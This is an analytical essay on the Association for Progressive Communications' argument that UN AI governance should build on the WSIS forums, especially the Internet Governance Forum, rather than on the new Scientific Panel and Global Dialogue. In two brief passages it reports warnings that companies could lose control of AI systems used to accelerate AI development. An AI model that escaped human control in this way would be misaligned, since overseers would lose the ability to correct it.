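# The Association for Progressive Communications, the WSIS+20 review and where AI should be governed

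## WSIS, its twenty-year review and the UN's new AI bodies

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005 to agree how governments and others should handle the spread of digital technology. The name also refers to the follow-up work, which has continued ever since. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly concluded a twenty-year review of that work, the WSIS+20 review. Earlier that year the Assembly had set up two new bodies on artificial intelligence, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, so diplomats were settling the future of the older institutions while they designed the newer ones. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network that dates from 1990, wanted AI governance to build on existing forums. How good an idea that is depends heavily on what those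 forums are and what powers they have.

### What governments agreed in Geneva and Tunis

In *Twenty Years On, What WSIS+20 Means for International Digital Governance*, Payne and McDonald (2026) credit WSIS with helping to create the policy field of internet governance, which barely existed when the summit began.

Governments adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action in Geneva. The declaration called for a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society", a phrase diplomats still repeat. The plan set out eleven action lines, policy areas such as infrastructure, capacity building, security, media and ethics. Two years later, in Tunis, governments listed UN agencies that could look after each line. Infrastructure went to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and media to UNESCO, its agency for education, science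 and culture. None of the eleven lines mentions AI by name.

The action lines created no new organisations. *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a blog post for APC whose author led the writing of the UN's twenty-year report on WSIS, describes them as 18 areas for policy discussion "rather than new institutional arrangements". The count is 18 because one line, on applications, splits into eight, including e-health and e-agriculture. Governments intended the lines to work this way. They agreed in the summit's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) that follow-up should not require "the creation of any new operational bodies", and that each agency should work within its existing mandate and resources.

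They also committed themselves to multistakeholder working, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments, but this has never meant an equal vote. Paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda reserves authority over internet-related public policy to states, as their "sovereign right", and describes everyone else's role in much softer terms.

### Does AI fall within internet governance?

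Before Tunis, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Process*, negotiators disagreed about whether internet governance meant only the management of technical resources or also included the economic and social questions the internet raises. A related dispute was whether governments should have more control over critical resources such as the domain name system. The UN Secretary-General appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance to study these questions, and governments built on its report.

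The Tunis Agenda defines internet governance broadly. Under paragraph 34, it is the work that governments, the private sector and civil society do, "in their respective roles", to develop and apply common principles, norms and rules, along with programmes and ways of making decisions, that affect the "evolution and use of the Internet". Under paragraphs 58 and 59, the field includes social and economic issues such as affordability, as well as naming and addressing.

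For AI, the important word is "use". If the narrow camp had won, the definition would exclude almost all AI. As written, it plausibly covers a good deal of it, including the systems that rank posts on a social network, the chatbots that people reach through a browser, and the collection of web pages as training data. The definition is harder to apply to a diagnostic model that runs on a hospital's own machines, or to the safety tests that a developer carries out before releasing a model. Those matter for AI governance but have little to do with how the internet evolves or how people use it. The definition therefore gives good grounds for discussing AI in an internet forum, but much weaker grounds for treating all of AI governance as a branch of internet governance.

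The mandate of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which governments also agreed in Tunis, offers two further openings for discussing AI. Under paragraph 72, the forum may discuss issues "that do not fall within the scope of any existing body" and should identify emerging issues and bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies. The "existing body" clause became less useful for AI once the UN had bodies devoted to it, but this did not affect the forum's task of identifying emerging issues.

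### The IGF, the WSIS Forum and the CSTD

Three bodies do most of the WSIS follow-up work. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is the only one of the three whose members are all governments. It reports to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which elects its 43 member states for four-year terms, according to ESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific.

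| | Who runs it | Who attends | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGF, yearly since 2006 | The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) hosts the secretariat; a Multistakeholder Advisory Group advises on the programme | Governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics | Nothing binding; it may make recommendations "where appropriate" |
| WSIS Forum, yearly since 2009 | ITU, with UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) | The same mix, with the agencies that look after the action lines | Nothing binding; participants compare practice and coordinate work on the action lines |
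| CSTD, in its WSIS role since 2006 | Its member states, with UNCTAD as secretariat | Member states; civil society and business can contribute | Advice and draft resolutions, which go to ECOSOC |

The IGF was designed to be weak. Paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda gives it no oversight function and makes it "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding", and APC calls it a "non-decisional forum" in its *APC Policy Explainer* (2025). The IGF has also made limited use of its power to recommend. Digital Watch attributes the forum's uneven attention to its mandate partly to a shortage of money and partly to disagreement over whether it should issue recommendations at all. The IGF's mandate was also temporary until the General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025, having renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015.

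The CSTD has a more direct route into intergovernmental decisions. ECOSOC told the commission in a 2006 resolution to review progress on WSIS and recommend next steps. It asked the commission to work with other stakeholders, but insisted on preserving its "intergovernmental nature". Each year until the 2025 review, the Secretary-General sent the CSTD a progress report and the commission drafted a resolution. ECOSOC adopted a version of it, and the General Assembly drew on that version in its own resolution on information technology and development. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) asks for the report every two years instead, and for the CSTD and ECOSOC to consider it on the same cycle. The process is slow and still produces only advice or exhortation, but it gives a point in the CSTD's draft a route to the General Assembly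 that points made in IGF workshops have traditionally lacked.

Some governments wanted more than this. The Tunis Agenda also called for "enhanced cooperation", a process to let governments carry out their role in international internet policy on an equal footing with each other. There is still no agreement on what it requires. Two CSTD working groups on the question, in 2013–14 and 2016–18, ended without agreed recommendations.

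### The Global Digital Compact and the two AI bodies

The second track began with the Global Digital Compact, the digital policy agreement that UN member states adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. In it they decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also promised, in paragraph 68, to build on the WSIS forums, "in particular" the IGF, when carrying out the compact. They left for later how the new AI bodies would relate to those forums.

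Negotiations on the details opened in January 2025. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* timetable, organisations had three weeks in February to send submissions, and a first full draft followed in March. Governments then went through the draft line by line over several readings. On 26 August the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote. The resolution contains the mandates of both bodies.

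The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and every candidate must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes one summary report a year synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may also produce shorter thematic briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments how strong the evidence for a risk is but has no mandate to tell them which law to pass.

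The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. All governments and "relevant stakeholders" can take part. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the shortage of computing capacity in developing countries. It includes a high-level segment for governments, and the panel presents its report there. At the end, two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary that is not binding and does not need the participants' agreement.

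In 2027, the co-chairs of the second dialogue are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, taking other stakeholders' contributions into account. These understandings, the nearest thing to a negotiated product, will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

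Both bodies are also restricted to non-military AI, so their work excludes autonomous weapons. Their secretariat support has to come from existing UN resources, and the Assembly could only encourage states, companies and foundations to contribute money voluntarily, including for the travel of participants from developing countries.

The dialogue looks much like the IGF, which is also an annual, open, non-binding conversation. It seems to differ mainly in having a scientific report to discuss, a segment for governments and a route into intergovernmental consultations. Non-governmental groups have a formal role, but Global Partners Digital's guide *UN AI Governance* rates the dialogue only "partly open" because civil society still faces barriers to taking part meaningfully. IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, reported that the first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026,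 just before that year's WSIS Forum.

### APC's history with these institutions

APC reports in *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024), its submission to the CSTD, that it took part in the preparatory meetings for WSIS and sat on the bureau that organised civil society's input. It also helped settle a dispute among activists over whether to demand new "communication rights" or defend existing human rights online. APC responded with an Internet Rights Charter, in which it interpreted existing rights for the internet.

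APC made its most lasting contribution through the Working Group on Internet Governance, which included one of its staff and one person from a member organisation. APC writes that it and academics in the group "helped conceptualise" the IGF. Its representatives later served several times on the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which a former APC executive director chaired. APC also helped start the regional IGFs in Africa and Latin America.

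APC for a time co-facilitated the action line on the "enabling environment" (laws and regulation), a rare role for a non-governmental body. It gave up the role because it could not afford to attend the meetings consistently. APC also sat on both working groups on enhanced cooperation and unsuccessfully proposed that the IGF set up a direct liaison with governments, so that developing countries in particular would have more say over the agenda.

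APC therefore has something of a stake in the institutions it defends. It helped to design the IGF and has held influential positions there, so it is likely to rate the forum more highly than a newcomer would. But few organisations know these bodies' weaknesses as well, and APC has complained about some of them for years.

### The timetable of the review

On 27 March 2025 the General Assembly decided how the review would work. Governments would negotiate the final text, with input from everyone else. The Assembly's president appointed two ambassadors, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, as co-facilitators to run the talks, as UN DESA's *WSIS+20 General Assembly Overall Review* (2025) explains. The main steps in 2025 were these:

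- 7–11 April: the CSTD discussed a twenty-year report on WSIS that UNCTAD had prepared from consultations going back to September 2023. The commission recommended it as an input to the Assembly's review, as Maniezzi (2025) of UNCTAD later told ECOSOC.
- 30 May: governments held their first preparatory meeting in New York.
- 20 June: the co-facilitators released an Elements Paper, an outline of themes and proposals for comment. GFMD's *How to engage in the WSIS+20 Review Process?* (2025), a guide for media organisations, lists a follow-up consultation with stakeholders on 29 July.
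- August: the co-facilitators issued the Zero Draft, the first full version of the outcome document. In the same month the Assembly created the two AI bodies.
- 13–14 October: governments and stakeholders commented on the Zero Draft in two days of online consultations, which CADE's *Informal WSIS+20 stakeholder consultations on the Zero Draft* (2025) describes.
- 7 November: the co-facilitators published the first revision, Rev1.
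- 3 December: they published Rev2, which left about two weeks for the remaining disagreements.
- 16–17 December: the General Assembly held its high-level meeting in New York and adopted the outcome document by consensus on the second day.

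## APC's case for building on WSIS and the Internet Governance Forum

APC built its case over about two years, while the UN's plans for AI were changing. It published its first main statement in May 2024, when governments were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact. By that December, governments had agreed to create the two AI bodies, and in July 2026 APC gave a keynote speech at one of them.

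### AI as a complication of older problems

APC first stated its case in *WSIS+20* (2024), a special edition of its flagship report series, Global Information Society Watch (GISWatch). It produced the edition with IT for Change, an Indian digital justice group, and WACC Global, a network that campaigns for communication rights. In the preface, Valeria Betancourt of APC and Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change wrote that they wanted to revitalise WSIS's 2003 vision, which they regarded as a promise still to be kept.

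In the introduction, Finlay and Betancourt (2024) ask what role WSIS should have among the other processes that now shape digital governance, what its unique strengths are, and how civil society and governments should respond to a context that has changed so much. They admit that the chapters may not answer these questions directly.

GISWatch (2024) launched the volume with ten full chapters and five thematic texts, none of which mentions AI in its title. Several are about who takes part in governance. Anriette Esterhuysen, APC's senior adviser on internet governance, asks in her title whether the multistakeholder approach is a "cornerstone, Achilles heel or 'fake news'". Gayatri Khandhadai asks whether technology companies are opting out of multistakeholder discussions, and Wolfgang Kleinwächter writes about the role of governments. Other contributors cover connectivity and its financing,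 gender, Indigenous peoples and the Pacific island states.

The introduction mentions AI only twice. Finlay and Betancourt say that innovations such as AI, quantum computing and robotics have made it harder to build norms and standards, and they expect the widespread use of AI to add to the environmental damage from digital technology. They treat AI more as something that makes existing problems worse than as a subject in its own right.

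APC is more troubled by the state of multistakeholder practice. It says developing countries did a lot to shape WSIS, partly because governments and civil society groups worked together at regional meetings beforehand, and large technology companies had little influence. It thinks commitment to this way of working is now faltering. The companies have become much more powerful, and there are so many forums that groups from the global South struggle to follow them, let alone influence them. APC still places the IGF "at the heart" of global digital cooperation because it sees no equivalent place for the public to take part, and it warns that a fragmented system is likely to reinforce inequality.

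The reason for this warning is presumably that each extra forum requires staff time and travel, which rich governments and large companies can fund more easily. That is plausible, but Finlay and Betancourt give no attendance figures, so their claim that participation has got worse is based on experience. The volume also carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent APC's views, so it is better evidence of how people around APC were thinking than of APC's formal policy.

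APC took a more official position the same month, in key messages to the organisers of that year's WSIS Forum. APC (2024) acknowledged that the Compact had taken the agenda beyond the internet policy issues that WSIS covered, and mentioned AI in particular. This is awkward for anyone who wants the WSIS bodies to handle AI, since being there first doesn't give them a claim to the subject. APC argued that the forums should complement each other, and that governments could treat the WSIS+20 review as a way to implement the Compact and follow up on both together. It recommended addressing the weaknesses of multistakeholder practice with guidelines that the NETmundial+10 meeting in Brazil had just adopted, which deal with unequal power and conflicts of interest.

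### Why APC wanted a single process

APC was more critical of the Compact after its adoption. In May it had credited the Compact with drawing attention to global inequality, but in its December submission to the CSTD it complained that digital inequality was "mentioned but not prioritised – a privilege given to AI".

The complaint depends on what Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa calls the digital inequality paradox, in which the digital gap can widen even while more people connect. As governments and businesses move services online, people without internet access become more marginalised. Applications also need more data and better phones over time, so people with poor connections fall behind too. APC concludes that without basic digital equality in developing countries, investment in any emerging technology, including AI, will only increase the gap.

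APC also sees AI as the latest in a series of fashions. It says UN agencies have spent twenty years moving from technology for development to the internet of things, big data and now AI, each time asking governments for new strategies. APC calls this a "next big thing" approach and thinks stronger institutions and more skilled people would help governments cope better with any new technology. The argument has some merit, but it would be a poor reason to neglect AI if AI turns out to matter far more than the internet of things did.

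When governments adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, they did not properly connect them with the existing WSIS follow-up, which APC believes wasted time. APC did not want the Compact to repeat this mistake, because developing-country governments already carry an "immense" burden in keeping up with global processes. It wrote that more duplication might serve "international digital bureaucrats" but would not help to bridge any divides.

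Much of the UN's digital work happens in Geneva, and APC worried that a new centre of activity in New York could politicise work that should focus on practical results, though it gave no example. It did not object to New York itself, and suggested in the same submission that the WSIS Forum might sometimes meet at UN headquarters there. Its concern seems to have been that the two centres would do overlapping work.

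APC asked for four main changes:

- The CSTD should oversee follow-up to the Compact together with WSIS, and should have more capacity to gather the information this would require.
- The IGF should get a long-term or permanent mandate and more capacity, starting with an executive coordinator, a post that existed in its early years.
- The WSIS Forum should continue under ITU and its partner agencies.
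- The WSIS agencies should cut the duplicate reporting that they already do.

Governments soon agreed to something close to the first request. Digital Watch reports that ECOSOC's 2025 resolution stressed the CSTD's role in following up on the Compact and the need to avoid duplication with WSIS. ECOSOC adopted the resolution by consensus, although the United States had cast the only vote against the draft in the CSTD.

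### A wider IGF

The co-facilitators of the review put off the subject of AI in their June 2025 Elements Paper, promising proposals in the Zero Draft after they had considered how the Compact should relate to WSIS. APC gave its own answer in its response, *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations*.

Its central proposal was a strengthened, permanent "IGF Plus". The mandate would recognise the national and regional IGFs that have grown up around the annual meeting, and the scope would include "broader digital governance as well as internet governance". The wider scope would make clear that the forum may discuss AI systems that have little to do with the internet.

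APC also asked governments to integrate the Compact's commitments into the WSIS framework, "using both IGF and WSIS Forum for AI dialogues". It did not elaborate, and the request can be read in at least two ways. APC may have wanted the UN to hold the planned Global Dialogue at these forums, or it may have wanted the forums to hold their own AI discussions while the Global Dialogue went ahead. The first option would have made the Global Dialogue part of an older institution and asked much more of governments.

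APC proposed that governments have their own regular discussion of internet-related public policy at the CSTD. It would be a standing item at the commission's annual session, with yearly reports from the relevant international organisations. Open discussion would take place at the IGF and the WSIS Forum. None of the three would gain the power to make binding rules.

This plan fits rather badly with APC's warning six months earlier, in December, that adding new tracks and themes would dilute the IGF's impact unless the forum first had the capacity to deal consistently with governments and other institutions. APC was referring to proposals such as a track for judges, and AI and the rest of digital governance would be a far larger addition. APC wanted the IGF to become stronger as well as broader, but its 2025 proposal does not include a way to pay for this.

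APC continued to put equality ahead of AI. It called persistent and growing digital inequality the most profound challenge facing WSIS, and proposed a global task force on financing, fair taxation of multinational technology companies and support for small, community-run networks. It raised AI mostly as part of these demands. For example, it wanted equitable development to be a core principle of data and AI governance, and companies to answer for violations of women's rights in their data and AI supply chains.

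### "A truly blank slate"

Raman Jit Singh Chima, APC's global programme director, made this argument on 7 July 2026, the second day of the first Global Dialogue. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Chima (2026) told governments he was uneasy about a conversation so focused on the future, because "it is rare to find a truly blank slate". AI has a history of booms and winters. He argued that this time may be different because companies and governments are deploying it across whole societies, where it affects vulnerable people and takes up the attention of institutions already under strain. Governments were still trying to get digital governance right when they came under pressure to "leapfrog" to AI.

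Chima said the processes that came out of WSIS, including the IGF and the CSTD, had shown the value of sustained work across several forums. He concluded that "AI governance should build on that, not replace [it]", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. He asked UN agencies to remember this as they planned the next dialogue, in New York, and designed other forums.

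Chima gave two examples of what building on earlier work might involve. Governments have already made commitments on gender equality in digital policy processes, and he thought the Global Dialogue could adopt these from the start. He also recalled Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance, which led UN member states to strengthen the protection of privacy. He believes the rush to use AI now puts those protections at risk. In both cases, AI negotiators would start with what governments have already agreed and spend their time on what is new, which is a more modest idea than moving AI into the IGF and easier to defend.

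Chima also applied the point about inequality to AI. He said developers may have collected data for AI models from people without an internet connection, or tested AI systems on them, but these people have no way to report what is happening or influence the rules. He added that plans for computing infrastructure are taking policymakers' attention away from the connections that communities want.

### The argument in four premises

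APC has not set out its argument formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. AI raises largely the same problems as earlier digital technologies, so bodies with experience of those problems are a good place to discuss it.
2. Parallel processes on overlapping subjects impose costs that developing countries and civil society groups can't easily bear.
3. The WSIS bodies are better at including people from outside government than new bodies are likely to be.
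4. Governments need to put basic digital equality first, or AI will make inequality worse.

There is good evidence that the issues overlap. At the Global Dialogue, another panellist pointed out that developers build many AI models from data scraped from the internet, that users reach them through the internet, and that AI systems increasingly rely on it to work with one another. But this does not show that the problems are largely the same. APC itself accepted in 2024 that the Compact went beyond the WSIS agenda. In the panel discussion after Chima's speech, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute warned that companies could lose control of AI systems as they use them to speed up AI development. It is hard to think of anything in twenty years of WSIS work that resembles this. How much of AI governance continues internet governance is therefore a judgement that depends a lot on which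 risks one takes most seriously.

The evidence on duplication is more concrete, though APC has not estimated the cost. Its best evidence may be that it had to give up its own role on an action line because it could not afford the meetings. Figures the UN has since published also seem to support its case. According to the United Nations transcript, a mapping of AI capacity-building work found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, and only 87 of them, about 14%, involved more than one entity. This shows that agencies seldom work together, but not necessarily that they duplicate each other's work. Some of the agencies with separate projects also run WSIS, so governing AI through the WSIS bodies would not fix the problem by itself.

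APC's argument about participation relies mostly on judgement. Its complaint about the negotiation of the Compact is fair. By its account, non-governmental groups could submit plenty of views but had virtually no chance to discuss them with governments. Five civil society coalitions made a similar complaint about the first Global Dialogue, noting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that opportunities for direct engagement with governments "remained limited". But APC does not compare the new bodies with the old ones, as it would need to do to support its premise. Some barriers also affect both. A co-chair of the Dialogue's human rights discussions reported that visa refusals had kept two people away, one of them an AI worker. The WSIS Forum met in the same city that week, so the refusals would have kept them out of that too.

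Accurate figures strongly support APC's point about inequality, though APC has not always used them. In December 2024 it wrote, wrongly, that more than half the world's population still had no internet access. In 2025 it used ITU's figures, under which 68% of people worldwide are online but only 38% of Africans. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Global Dialogue that, by Microsoft's measure, 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI, against 15% in the global South. He expected the rate in the North to be more than double that in the South within a year. The gap is large and appears to be growing, but these figures do not establish APC's claim that any investment in AI must widen it. Some investments, such as models that work well in African languages, might narrow it.

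Another problem with this last premise is that it concerns what governments should work on first, whereas APC's conclusion concerns where they should do that work. A new AI body could put inequality at the top of its agenda, and APC itself says that governments and agencies neglected digital inequality during two decades of WSIS follow-up. The case for the older forums therefore rests mainly on the other three premises. These seem good enough to justify coordinating the two sets of institutions, but much weaker as reasons for making the IGF the main place where governments discuss AI.

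### Does APC oppose the new AI bodies?

APC wants to connect the new bodies to existing institutions, and it does not reject them or ask governments to abolish them in any of these documents. Its strongest request of this kind was for the CSTD to oversee follow-up to the Compact, which would plausibly have brought the Compact's AI commitments under a WSIS body's review. The 2025 line about AI dialogues can be read as going further, but APC wrote it before the General Assembly had settled how the Global Dialogue would work. APC made no proposal about the Scientific Panel in the December submission, the 2025 response or the keynote, so its case is about forums for discussion and follow-up and leaves open who should assess the scientific evidence.

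By July 2026 APC was working inside the new system. Chima assumed there would be a second dialogue and promised that civil society would contribute to it "through collaboration, through challenge, and through imagination". *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026), APC's account of that week in Geneva, describes APC pursuing the same priorities across both events, including finance for community networks, corporate accountability and human rights. APC also published the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). In it, the two coalitions called on the Global Dialogue to deliver an AI paradigm led by the global South, which suggests they did not want to close it.

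The five coalitions behind the civil society read-out made the most practical proposal for linking the institutions. One of them represents civil society members of the Gender in Digital Coalition, to which APC belongs. The Global Network Initiative text calls the first dialogue "a welcome beginning" and notes that the 2026 IGF, in Nairobi, falls midway between the first and second dialogues. The coalitions want the second dialogue's co-chairs to attend the IGF, consult participants and use what they hear to develop their agenda. This would not require a new mandate or a General Assembly vote, but it would depend on the co-chairs choosing to attend.

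## The case for separate AI bodies and the objections to APC's view

Asking the co-chairs of an AI forum to attend the IGF makes sense only if the IGF has something to offer them. Some supporters of the new AI bodies leave the IGF out of their plans, and some developing-country governments doubt that forums like it serve them well.

### A seat for every state

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) makes a detailed case for a dedicated UN track. Camelli and de Mooij both work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation (CIC), a research centre on multilateral policy. They begin with how few countries and companies control AI. According to ITU figures they cite, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs. Camelli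 and de Mooij expect rules set by small groups of states or by the market to favour those who already hold power. They accept that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring every government together with the companies and with groups that represent the public.

They add that 118 countries remain outside international AI governance initiatives. But this figure comes from a September 2024 UN report, which predates the Dialogue and covers only initiatives spanning several regions, leaving out regional work.

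The argument about scientific advice is stronger. Many governments cannot test advanced AI models and depend on what developers tell them. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Scientific Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. None of the WSIS bodies has a standing group of scientists to give such advice.

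CIC's researchers want the Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes:

- On risks, a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and a declaration on AI and the integrity of information.
- On benefits, a framework for access to computing power, data and skills, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
- On rules, a mechanism to help different national regulations work together, and a paper on how to coordinate the institutions involved.

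The process would take 24 months, from consultations to a text that governments negotiate and send to the General Assembly. Companies and civil society would contribute at each stage, but governments would keep full control of the result. Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness advanced only once governments had combined scattered initiatives into one agreement.

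The plan would be difficult to carry out because it describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format". To produce a roadmap, governments would have to stretch the 2027 consultations on common understandings considerably or agree a new mandate. The plan also says little about WSIS. Its list of bodies that the Dialogue should not replace includes ITU, UNESCO and the G20 but omits the IGF.

Support for a UN track extends beyond New York think tanks. The European Union's statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) welcomed the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The technology industry is more guarded. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications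 companies, welcomed the Dialogue as a place to exchange good practice but opposed negotiated outcomes, consensus text and prescriptive recommendations, a position that would rule out the roadmap.

### Developing-country governments and the multistakeholder model

Developing countries negotiate at the UN largely through the Group of 77 (G77) and China. In its analysis of the WSIS+20 outcome, Global Partners Digital reports that members of the group complained of a governance deficit, in which governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect developing countries. The complaint was sharpest in the talks on multistakeholder working and the future of the IGF, where negotiators also argued over whether the forum should have a segment for governments.

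This is a second-hand account from a group that favours multistakeholder forums, but India said something similar on the record. In Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a transcript of the meeting that adopted the outcome, India supported the IGF's approach and welcomed its permanence, but insisted on "the primary role of states" in global decision-making. Saudi Arabia also stressed governments' responsibilities under the Tunis Agenda.

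The likely reason for this position is that influence in an open forum goes to those who can send people, prepare papers and organise sessions, and large companies and well-funded Northern organisations do this best. In the General Assembly, a poor country has one vote, the same as a rich one. A government that cannot match a technology company's staff may reasonably prefer a place where staff numbers matter less.

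The G77 wants AI governance to have such a place. When the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel in February 2026, Uruguay spoke for the group in favour of "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomed the recommended members and called for a transparent, merit-based and regionally diverse selection process.

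This does not make the group hostile to the IGF. India, for example, wants both a permanent IGF and a stronger role for states. The group's members also disagree on many issues, including human rights.

### The United States position

The United States objects to any UN governance of AI, and its position has barely changed since the Dialogue began. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, records American opposition at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch.

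The following month, the United States (2025) returned edits to the Zero Draft that placed a reserve, a notice that it had not agreed, on every paragraph about AI and internet governance, including the one that made the IGF permanent. When the Assembly adopted the final text that December, the American representative did not call a vote but rejected the text's references to the Global Digital Compact and the Scientific Panel. The representative supported a multistakeholder model for the internet but expressed "serious reservations" about international organisations setting a standard that legitimises international governance of it.

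The United States forced a vote on the panel's members in February 2026. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee.

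Eight days later, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would stop AI from delivering its benefits. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

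Neither UN body can regulate anything, so talk of control seems exaggerated. The more serious worry is that non-binding text gains authority over time. CIC's plan to turn a discussion forum into a source of negotiated agreements suggests this worry has some basis. The United States also does not refuse all talks between governments. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

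For APC, the American position means that moving AI into the WSIS bodies would not avoid the conflict. The United States accepts the IGF more readily than the Scientific Panel, but might become less accepting if the IGF gained influence over AI.

### Allies who want the lessons of WSIS

Groups close to APC accept that the new bodies exist and try to improve them. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) complain that many leading participants in AI governance seem unfamiliar with the history of internet governance or uninterested in it. Pielemeier and Hickok work for the Global Network Initiative, which promotes human rights in the technology sector, and Kakkar works for the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi.

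They credit WSIS with opening digital policy to people outside government, linking that policy to development, and treating access as a matter of cost, skills and local content as well as cables. They also think governments were wise not to pursue a global treaty or put technical standards under UN control. They want the Dialogue to use the IGF's network of national and regional forums instead of building its own. But they acknowledge persistent criticism that WSIS produced few concrete results and little accountability, and ask the Dialogue to secure commitments and track them.

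These lessons conflict. WSIS was flexible because it required nothing specific of anyone, which is probably also why so little came of it. Publicly tracking voluntary promises is a sensible compromise, though it works only if companies and governments care about their reputations.

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), which lists APC among its 25 members, made more specific demands in a submission to the Dialogue on 7 May 2026. It asked for a standing agenda item on human rights and gender equality, and for recommendations on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit because they violate human rights law. It wanted non-governmental participants to have at least half the speaking time, and a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs, including when they draft their summary. It also wanted working groups to continue between annual meetings and pass their results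 to the IGF and other UN forums.

The coalition sees the Dialogue's "unique value" as its opportunity to bring coherence to AI governance across the UN system. That is a larger role than APC gave the Dialogue in its own documents. APC's membership in the coalition is further evidence that it wants to connect the two systems, though it may not have written or considered every line of the joint text.

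### Does the IGF's remit cover AI beyond the internet?

APC repeats its request for a wider scope and also argues that the IGF's remit has already widened in practice. In its *Input to the Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 outcome document*, APC says the IGF now discusses "all aspects of the digital world" and asks governments to recognise this.

Critics can reply that if the remit already covered AI, it would not need new wording. The Compact, which APC quotes in support, calls the IGF the main multistakeholder platform for "internet governance issues". Global Partners Digital reports that during the negotiations, the EU and others also wanted to keep the WSIS framework technology-neutral and leave AI governance to the approach in the Compact.

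APC has the stronger argument if the forum only discusses AI. The Tunis Agenda lets the forum take up emerging issues, and a discussion body hardly needs precise legal authority for each subject. Expertise is a harder problem, especially on the risk of losing control of AI. By September 2026, that risk had led several American AI industry leaders to call for a coordinated slowdown, according to Xinhua, and Guterres asked the leading countries to share information on emerging safety risks. Judging such risks requires people who test advanced models, and an internet policy forum may not attract them.

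The Global Digital Rights Coalition would answer that the Dialogue should move beyond "AI safety" and address harms that people already suffer, such as exploitative data work and AI-generated sexual images, rather than "hypothetical future risks". These harms deserve attention, but they don't justify neglecting future risks.

The Assembly's final wording settles the formal question, but the practical one is still open. Answering it would mean counting the sessions on topics such as model testing in several years of IGF programmes, noting whether developers and government testing institutes took part, and checking whether any of them used the results.

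### Can a forum govern without deciding?

Supporters of a negotiated roadmap think discussion alone is not enough. Defenders of the IGF can reply that developing shared principles and norms does not require a vote. The Dialogue cannot make decisions either, and its link to consultations among governments may produce little. The first co-chairs reported continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second pair of co-chairs have until governments review the Compact in September 2027 to narrow these differences.

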